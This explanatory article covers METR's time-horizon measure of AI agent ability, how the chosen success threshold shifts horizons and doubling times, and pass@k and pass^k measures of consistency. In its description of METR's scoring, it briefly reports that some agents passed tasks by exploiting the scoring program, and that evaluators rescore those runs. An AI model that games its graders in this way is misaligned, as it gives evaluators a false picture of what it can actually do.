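# Why the chosen reliability threshold changes conclusions about AI progress

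## What does it mean to say that an AI can do a task?

A success threshold is the success rate, such as 50%, 80% or 99%, that an AI system must reach before an evaluator counts it as able to do a task. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%. A higher threshold makes the same system look less able and delays the date at which AI counts as reaching a milestone, such as finishing a month-long software project. Researchers disagree about whether it also changes the measured speed of progress.

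Evaluators need a threshold because AI agents are inconsistent. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Its output is partly random, so with identical instructions it may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose it succeeds on six attempts out of ten. Someone who can easily check the result and try again may fairly say that the agent can fix the bug, while someone who has to rely on a single attempt would say that it can't, because they need a higher success rate.

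Success also depends on how hard the task is, so a statement about ability needs a scale of difficulty as well as a threshold. The best-known scale is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. An AI's time horizon is the task length, on this scale, at which its predicted success rate equals the threshold. The 50% and 80% horizons are the time horizons at thresholds of 50% and 80%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

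METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take a person from one minute to around 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, while writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench, which take a person about eight hours each. A program scores every task.

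METR first times people doing the tasks. Most are contractors who work professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI agents, and on the HCAST tasks they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary mean does. On HCAST, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of roughly 460 human attempts, so the people were not fully reliable on these tasks either. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable human time and estimated one.

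The human times are a weakness in the method. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI time horizons by 28–47%.

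Kwa and colleagues ran each AI agent about eight times on each task, and METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. When a task has a graded score, such as the agent's error rate, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance, so partial progress on a hard task usually counts as a failure. Staff also look for runs in which an agent passed by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them.

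METR has changed the tasks twice since then, because they had become too easy for the best models. METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks, in January. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only five of the 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of its tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next update. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

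### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a human completion time for each task and a success rate for each agent on each task. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all their models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that announced the paper, attributes the lower success on longer tasks to agents having more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step.

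For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. It is the agent's reliability curve, and its equation is

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h50)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h50 is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how steeply the curve falls. The fit uses the values of h50 and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

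When t equals h50, the term (t/h50)^b is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the slope. The term is also the odds of failure, the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding, so each doubling of task length multiplies those odds by 2^b.

To get the horizon at some other threshold p, set success(t) equal to p and solve for t. Turning both sides upside down gives 1/p = 1 + (t/h50)^b. Subtracting 1 leaves (1−p)/p = (t/h50)^b. Raising both sides to the power 1/b and multiplying by h50 gives

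horizon at threshold p = h50 × ((1−p)/p)^(1/b)

At p = 80%, (1−p)/p is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h50 × (1/4)^(1/b). The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, b. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b = 1, half when b = 2 (a steeper curve), and a tenth when b = 0.6.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon more generally, without assuming a logistic curve. Their horizon is the human time at which the true curve of success against human time, for a stated population of tasks, passes through p. This works for any steadily falling curve, and other shapes fit some of the data better than the logistic. Under this definition, a horizon depends on the population of tasks as well as on the AI.

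OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR evaluated in August 2025, is a convenient example. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a figure from METR's evaluation that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 is now far from the state of the art. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 newer models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

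The ratio between 137 minutes and 25 minutes is about 5.5, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.81. With h50 and b in hand, the formula gives a horizon at any threshold:

| Success threshold | (1−p)/p | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | about 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 1/4 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 1/9 | about 9 minutes |

The 20% and 90% rows are calculated from the other two, and METR did not publish them. All four rows describe the same system on the same set of tasks. Someone who requires a 20% chance of success could say GPT-5 can do tasks that take more than a day's work, while someone who requires 90% could say it can do nine-minute tasks.

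The threshold can change which model ranks first. Just before GPT-5, according to figures relayed by tdo, xAI's Grok 4 led at 50%, with 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tied for the lead at 20 minutes. Gaps this small are well within the margin of error, so they provide little evidence about which model was better.

The margins of error are generally wide. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes. When METR measured GPT-5 again on version 1.1 of the suite, the estimate rose by 55% to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. That increase is still small compared with the 5.5-fold difference between the horizons at the two thresholds.

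### Why the headline figure uses 50%

Kwa and colleagues took the 50% point from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. That theory places a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale, and the two are equal when the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. METR replaced difficulty with the time humans take to complete a task.

The 50% threshold also has a practical advantage. In the formula, the fraction (1−p)/p is 1 at p = 50%, so the slope drops out. At any other threshold, an error in the slope causes an error in the horizon. Kwa and colleagues computed the 80% horizon to check whether choosing 50% had affected the long-run trend, and found a similar doubling time. In a later note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" (METR (2026)).

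The same note points out that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks and no worse on short ones, the best-fitting curve may become flatter, and the 80% horizon may fall.

METR showed how strong this effect can be by taking the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026, and changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the whole fitted curve flatter. Across recent models, reasonable alternative ways of fitting the curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

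The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon, and its known errors mostly make it too low. Noise in the human times tends to lower it, as did a mistake in METR's fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too flat until METR corrected it in March 2026. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes predates that correction and is probably somewhat low. The 50% horizon is also uncertain at the high end, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on the version 1.1 suite are unreliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

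These are all statistical reasons. None of them implies that a 50% success rate is good enough for someone who wants the work done.

### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long an AI can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. Running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon. Many short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that can only be understood in light of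 the earlier ones.

An AI with a two-hour horizon can still fail many shorter tasks, so the horizon doesn't show that it can take over all work that lasts two hours or less. GPT-5's fitted curve predicts a success rate of about 66% on one-hour tasks, or about one failure in three, even though these tasks are less than half as long as its 50% horizon. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

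The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When its researchers applied the method to other areas, they found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

Even within software, the human in the definition is someone new to the project. METR compares this person to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who has to work out things that a regular member of the team already knows. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A job that takes an experienced maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of several hours, and a two-hour horizon may correspond to much less than two hours of that maintainer's work.

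Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. The average task had about three of these features, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of equal length, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature.

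## Does AI progress look slower at a higher threshold?

An AI's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, but the two grow at the same rate if the ratio between them stays the same from one generation of models to the next. Under METR's logistic curve, that ratio depends only on the slope, b. The threshold therefore affects the measured speed of progress only if newer models have steeper or flatter reliability curves than older ones.

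### If the slope stays the same

If b is fixed, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, about 0.18 for GPT-5. When the 50% horizon doubles, the 80% and 90% horizons therefore double too. On a logarithmic chart, the trends are parallel lines, and the 80% trend reaches any given horizon some months after the 50% trend.

The delay depends on how many doublings separate the two horizons. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, because 2^2.3 is about 5. If horizons double every 7 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 16 months after the 50% horizon did. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay is about 8 months. For any threshold,

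lag = doubling time × log2(p/(1−p)) / b

GPT-5's slope of roughly 0.81 makes its gap slightly more than fivefold, and gives these lags behind the 50% horizon:

| Success threshold | Doublings behind | Lag if horizons double every 7 months | Lag if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 3.9 | 27 months | 14 months |
| 95% | 5.2 | 37 months | 19 months |

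Faster progress shortens the lag between the 50% and 80% horizons, even though the ratio between them stays the same. It also appears at every threshold at once because the trends describe the same models, so if the 50% trend speeds up in 2024, the 80% trend does too.

The observed lag between the 50% and 80% horizons is about as long as expected. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. On the original task suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 8.5 minutes for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 56 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. The best 50% horizon therefore passed 25 minutes sometime between 6 and 21 months before GPT-5's release.

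### If the slope changes

When b changes between an old model and a new one, the horizons grow by different amounts:

growth at 80% = growth at 50% × 4^(1/b_old − 1/b_new)

Suppose the 50% horizon grows 16-fold, which is four doublings, over 28 months. The table shows what happens at 80% in three cases.

| Slope | Growth at 50% | Growth at 80% | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
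| Constant | 16-fold | 16-fold | 7 months | 7 months |
| Rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 16-fold | about 28-fold | 7 months | 5.8 months |
| Falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 16-fold | about 9-fold | 7 months | 8.8 months |

A steeper curve brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon while the curve is steepening and slower while it is flattening. The effect is larger at higher thresholds, because the 4 in the formula becomes 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. If the logistic curve still held at 99%, a fall in slope from 0.8 to 0.6 would leave only 2.4-fold growth in the 99% horizon.

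A single change in slope shifts the 80% trend once, and then the two horizons grow at the same rate again. Their doubling times stay different only if the slope keeps changing. The 80% horizon cannot grow faster indefinitely, because it can never exceed the 50% horizon. However steep the curve becomes, an 80% horizon that starts 5.5 times shorter can gain at most 2.5 doublings on the 50% horizon, although it can fall behind without limit.

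### How fast the horizons have grown

METR published these doubling times for the 50% horizon in January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals for some of them:

| Models included | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses the original suite's estimates for pre-2023 models, which METR did not retest. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, between the version 1.1 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. By either measure, horizons have recently doubled much faster than every seven months, the rate METR first reported.

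Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the 50% and 80% trends were very similar. METR still describes them as "very similar" and expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

The choice of tasks has clearly affected the measured speed of progress. With the threshold fixed at 50%, the move to version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The subject of the tasks may also matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is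 harder to check.

Errors in the human times affect the measured rate of progress less than they affect the horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time wouldn't change. In the November 2026 robustness check, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

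An error that grows with task length could still distort the measured speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. METR reports a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in estimated task times could exaggerate or hide the acceleration in 2025, since most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. Both problems would affect the 50% and 80% trends alike.

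The exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve either. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still give exponential growth.

### Whether the slope has changed

For most of the record, the slope has not clearly risen or fallen. In METR's fits on the original suite, the 50% horizon was between 4.3 and 6.8 times the 80% horizon for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Over those 32 months, the 50% horizon grew from 5.4 minutes to 173, and the 80% horizon grew from about 1 minute to about 32. Both grew roughly 32-fold, doubling about every 6.4 months.

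Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did not fit the pattern. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 289 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only about 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.6. Its 50% horizon was 67% longer than that of OpenAI's model, while its 80% horizon was about 16% shorter. Opus 4.6 had a similar ratio a few months later. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the paper's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, for a ratio of about 10 and a slope of about 0.6.

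Some readers took this as a real change. In the comments on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the version 1.1 results, one reader called it a big break in trend, since the two horizons had previously moved together. Another looked only at the 80% chart and saw stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid improvement as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), then a return to the earlier pace after o3. If the slope is falling, the 80% horizon is now growing more slowly than the headline figure.

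The statistical evidence for a falling slope is thin. In one regression on METR's fits, OpenAI's curves became flatter over time (p ≈ 0.04), but the earliest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, had by far the steepest curve. The ratios for the later OpenAI models show no steady trend. Across all companies, the flattening became statistically significant only once the analysis included Claude Opus 4.5.

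The slope of a single model is also hard to estimate. On the original suite, the ratio of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon was 10.6. On version 1.1, its 50% horizon was 320 minutes and METR staff put its 80% horizon at 42 minutes, which lowers the ratio to 7.6. When METR tested the effect of counting Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, that model's ratio fell from about 10 to less than 4.5.

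Those failures on easy tasks were real, and they matter to anyone who needs reliable work. But if they cluster on a few odd tasks, a smooth curve spreads their effect over tasks of every length. The 80% horizon then comes out shorter than the success rates on tasks of that length justify.

### How much the two trends can confirm each other

The agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR gets both horizons from the same two fitted numbers. An agent's results on eight-hour tasks therefore affect its 80% horizon, even when that horizon is under an hour.

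The long-run trends at the 50% and 80% thresholds also look alike because, unless the slope changes a great deal, both mostly reflect growth in the 50% horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon doubled five times. Moving from the lowest to the highest ratio between the two horizons among OpenAI's models in that period would change the 80% horizon by only about two thirds of a doubling.

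The agreement is still somewhat informative because METR fits a separate slope for each model, so the ratio could have moved away from five. If models had become far better at long tasks while remaining just as unreliable on short ones, the fitted curves should have become much flatter over the years, but before late 2025 they mostly did not.

A better test would estimate the upper part of the curve separately from the lower part. METR recommends a spline, a flexible curve that can bend in several places, constrained so that it never rises as tasks get longer. But METR also says its suite has too few tasks to support many more parameters. It found that the choice of curve alone can change a recent model's 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

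The 80% horizon doubled about five times from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the last model's horizon were off by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time could be anywhere between about 5.3 and 8 months. Over half a year, in which horizons might double only once or twice, the same error could hide a real slowdown at 80% or create a false one. The data therefore support similar growth at 50% and 80% up to late 2025, but they are too noisy to show whether the growth rates have differed since then.

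In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which slightly lowered the measured growth rate at both the 50% and 80% thresholds. According to METR, the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. It generally raised 80% horizons, with larger increases for earlier models.

### What the reanalyses with one slope add

METR compared curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one slope for all models did best. Under that curve, Opus 4.6's horizons become roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes. Their ratio is 5.2, about the same as GPT-5's, so the apparent break disappears.

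A shared slope predicts better because estimates of each model's own slope are so noisy that the noise outweighs the benefit of fitting them separately. This doesn't show that all models have the same slope, since a real but modest change could go unnoticed in such data. A shared slope also makes the ratio equal for every model by assumption.

Nguyen and Fithian also used one slope for all 26 AI systems in their October 2026 reanalysis, but they let task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted held-out results better than the plain shared-slope curve on all 12 measures, some of which test the 80% horizon directly. Most of the improvement came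 from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, their curves nearly matched the plain shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

Their result implies that a small gain in ability quickly raises a horizon from 2 minutes to 30, and the 80% horizon goes through this range later than the 50% horizon does. In their simpler model, this is because the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon of a system that is weaker by a fixed amount of ability. By METR's figures, the best 50% horizon had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, while GPT-5's 80% horizon was still 25 minutes that August. The 80% horizon could therefore have grown faster than the 50% horizon for a while, even with no change in slope.

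A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), shows that the level can move far without affecting growth. It lets the slope vary between tasks instead of between AI systems, and allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. If growth is exponential, it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

The 80% horizon then depends on whether "80%" means the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length or on a task picked at random from those of that length. The horizon for random tasks is shorter because the hardest ones pull down the success rate. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Moss got 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

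In Moss's exponential model, all these horizons grow at the same rate. The average-task 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 5 months, and the random-task 80% horizon trails it by 25 months, whether the milestone is a one-month task or a 125-year task. If growth speeds up over time, the lag shrinks. In one accelerating version, the random-task 80% horizon reaches one-month tasks 14 months after the 50% horizon does, and 125-year tasks 12 months after.

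In the comments, METR staff disputed the levels, arguing that METR's 80% horizon is already closer to the random-task version because the fit includes every attempt at every task of a given length. Moss accepted that METR does not compute the average-task version, but doubted that its method matches the random-task one either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The three 80% horizons under discussion, probably for Opus 4.5, were 5, 42 and 110 minutes.

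### A threshold set by human success rates

On long tasks, a fixed AI success threshold of 50% or 80% is higher than the success rate METR's contractors achieved. Like AI's, their success rate fell as tasks got longer. A logistic curve fitted to their results has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56, and it predicts a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks.

One reanalysis of METR's data replaced the fixed threshold with the human contractors' success rate at each task length. An AI's horizon is then the length of the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as the contractors. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with about every 7 months at a fixed 50% threshold.

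The new horizon is the point where the AI's curve crosses the human one. The odds of failure are (t/h50)^b for the AI and (t/hH)^bH for the humans, where hH is the human 50% horizon and bH the human slope. Setting them equal and solving for t gives

human-relative horizon = (h50^b / hH^bH)^(1/(b−bH))

METR's fitted parameters for GPT-5 give a slope of 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 that its rounded horizons imply. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the formula puts the crossing point at about 268 minutes, or four and a half hours. GPT-5 and the contractors both succeed about 36% of the time at that length, so that is GPT-5's effective threshold. The threshold falls as the crossing point moves to longer tasks.

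This explains most of the faster growth. In the formula, the human-relative horizon is proportional to h50 raised to the power b/(b−bH). For GPT-5 that power is 0.84/0.28, or 3, so each doubling of the 50% horizon doubles the human-relative horizon three times. The same AI test results that give a seven-month doubling time for the 50% horizon therefore give about 2.3 months for the human-relative horizon, even if the AI slope doesn't change. If the AI curves also flatten towards the human one, the human-relative horizon grows even faster.

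When a model's slope is close to the human slope, b − bH is close to zero and the crossing point can fall almost anywhere. The human-relative horizon was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope nearly matched the human one. At that length, both curves predict about one success in 250,000 attempts. According to the reanalysis, the figure should not be taken literally, because no task in the suite is anywhere near that long.

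The result also depends heavily on how good the humans are. The contractors may not have had enough incentive to persist with the longest tasks, and METR notes that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The reanalysis therefore tried a more capable hypothetical group that succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, but performs almost the same on the shortest ones. This flattens the human curve and reduces Opus 4.5's horizon from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, the task length at which both it and the hypothetical humans succeed about 77% of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max moves slightly ahead, at 39 minutes.

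Comparing AI with people makes sense for judging whether AI has reached human level. But the 1.9-month doubling time is only as reliable as the human success rates on long tasks, and METR did not collect those rates as a standard of human performance.

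## Do AI systems fail at random or on the same tasks every time?

Two different systems can have the same 50% success rate. A random system has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at any task. A consistent system always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. If all the tasks take people two hours, both systems have a 50% horizon of two hours.

GPT-5 fails partly at random and partly on the same tasks every time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all six of METR's runs on only one task in 64 and failed all six on another one in 64. About 97% of tasks would then have had mixed results, so most of its failures were not random.

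Six runs can't show that a system always succeeds or always fails, though. If GPT-5 has a 90% chance of success on a task, it will pass all six runs 53% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) notes that an agent with a 10% chance of success on a task will fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time. The small coding agent in that study failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then made another 664 attempts at those 83 tasks. Only 10 attempts succeeded, on 7 of the tasks. This agent therefore had almost no chance of success on most of the 83.

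### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Researchers use two measures to tell random failure from consistent failure. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits cases where one success is enough, as for a programmer with good tests or an attacker who can keep trying. The other, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If q is a system's chance of success on a given task, then

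pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1−q)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of q^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. Consider two systems that each succeed 50% of the time, one failing at random and the other always failing on the same half of the tasks. With five attempts, the random system fails every time with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%, so its pass@5 is about 97%. Its pass^5 is about 3%. The consistent system scores 50% on both, because repeating a task gives the same result.

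| System | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Consistent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Like GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The last row assumes that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each of the tasks with mixed results.

Researchers who test code generation were already using pass@k, because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. The other measure, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent talks to a customer simulated by a second language model and looks up and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. Yao and colleagues wanted to measure consistency because a company repeatedly handles similar requests.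 The simulated customer's wording varies between runs, so pass^k also reflects how well the agent handles small changes in the conversation. Later work, including *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), has used the benchmark to measure consistency.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. Yao and colleagues presented this as a steep drop. But if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so even then many of its failures came from the same tasks.

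### How to estimate them

Nobody knows q exactly, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, but on average it is too high. Yao and colleagues instead take every possible group of k runs and calculate the share in which all of them succeeded. With C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

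pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight, and 20 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%. The simpler estimate would give 42%. Since only two runs failed, every group of three contains a success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

This method gives a pass^k of zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to compare models on difficult tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the simpler estimate for its 20 runs per task. That estimate gives Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, a pass^20 of 17.6%, although the model passed all 20 runs on only 13.4% of the tasks.

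### Equal averages, opposite patterns

Li and colleagues tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. Their program compares the final database with the correct one, and any missing or extra change counts as a failure. The table shows how many tasks four of the models solved in all 20 runs, in some of them, or in none.

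| Model | Average success | All 20 runs | Some runs | No runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra is close to the consistent system and Kimi-K3 is much closer to the random one. Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. If a task counts only when every run succeeds, Astra can do more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. If one success in 20 is enough, Kimi-K3 can do 476 tasks and Astra 360.

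Kimi-K3 evidently can do most of these tasks, but often doesn't. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) traces such failures to chance errors in choosing tools, which build up over a run. Astra's failures are easier to plan around, because a company can learn which tasks to give to someone else.

Consistency also depends on the tasks. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work, GPT-6 Astra was much less consistent:

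| Model | One attempt | All of 8 attempts | At least one of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 44% |

*cua-speedrun* (2026) ran Astra five times on each of 50 desktop computer tasks. Astra succeeded in 87.2% of runs (pass@1) and completed 88.0% of tasks at least once (pass@5). These figures imply that six tasks it never completed accounted for 30 of its 32 failures. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, consistency varied with the decision the task called for. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent when the right decision was to go ahead, and Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent when it was to stop.

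### What retries can fix

Retrying helps when a system fails at random, but not when it fails on the same tasks every time. A system with a 50% chance of success on each attempt needs two attempts on average. Claude Opus 5.5's results on *FinancialAuditBench* show both kinds of failure. A second attempt raised its success rate from 69% to 79%, but six more raised it only to 87%. If it had a 69% chance on every task at each attempt, two attempts would have given 90% and eight almost 100%.

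All these figures assume that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Automatic tests can often do this for code, but they make mistakes. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and found that for the median agent, stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had passed the original tests.

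Outside programming, a failed attempt can look much like a successful one. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message and no open question. In 67%, it also changed the records at least once and got no error message from its last tool call.

Suppose a system that fails at random retries until a run passes all of these checks, and every correct run passes them. Out of 100 attempts, 50 are correct and pass, about 34 are wrong and pass anyway, and the other 16 lead to a retry. The accepted result is therefore right in 50 of 84 cases, or about 60%, no matter how many retries the system makes. A perfect check would bring the same system close to 100%.

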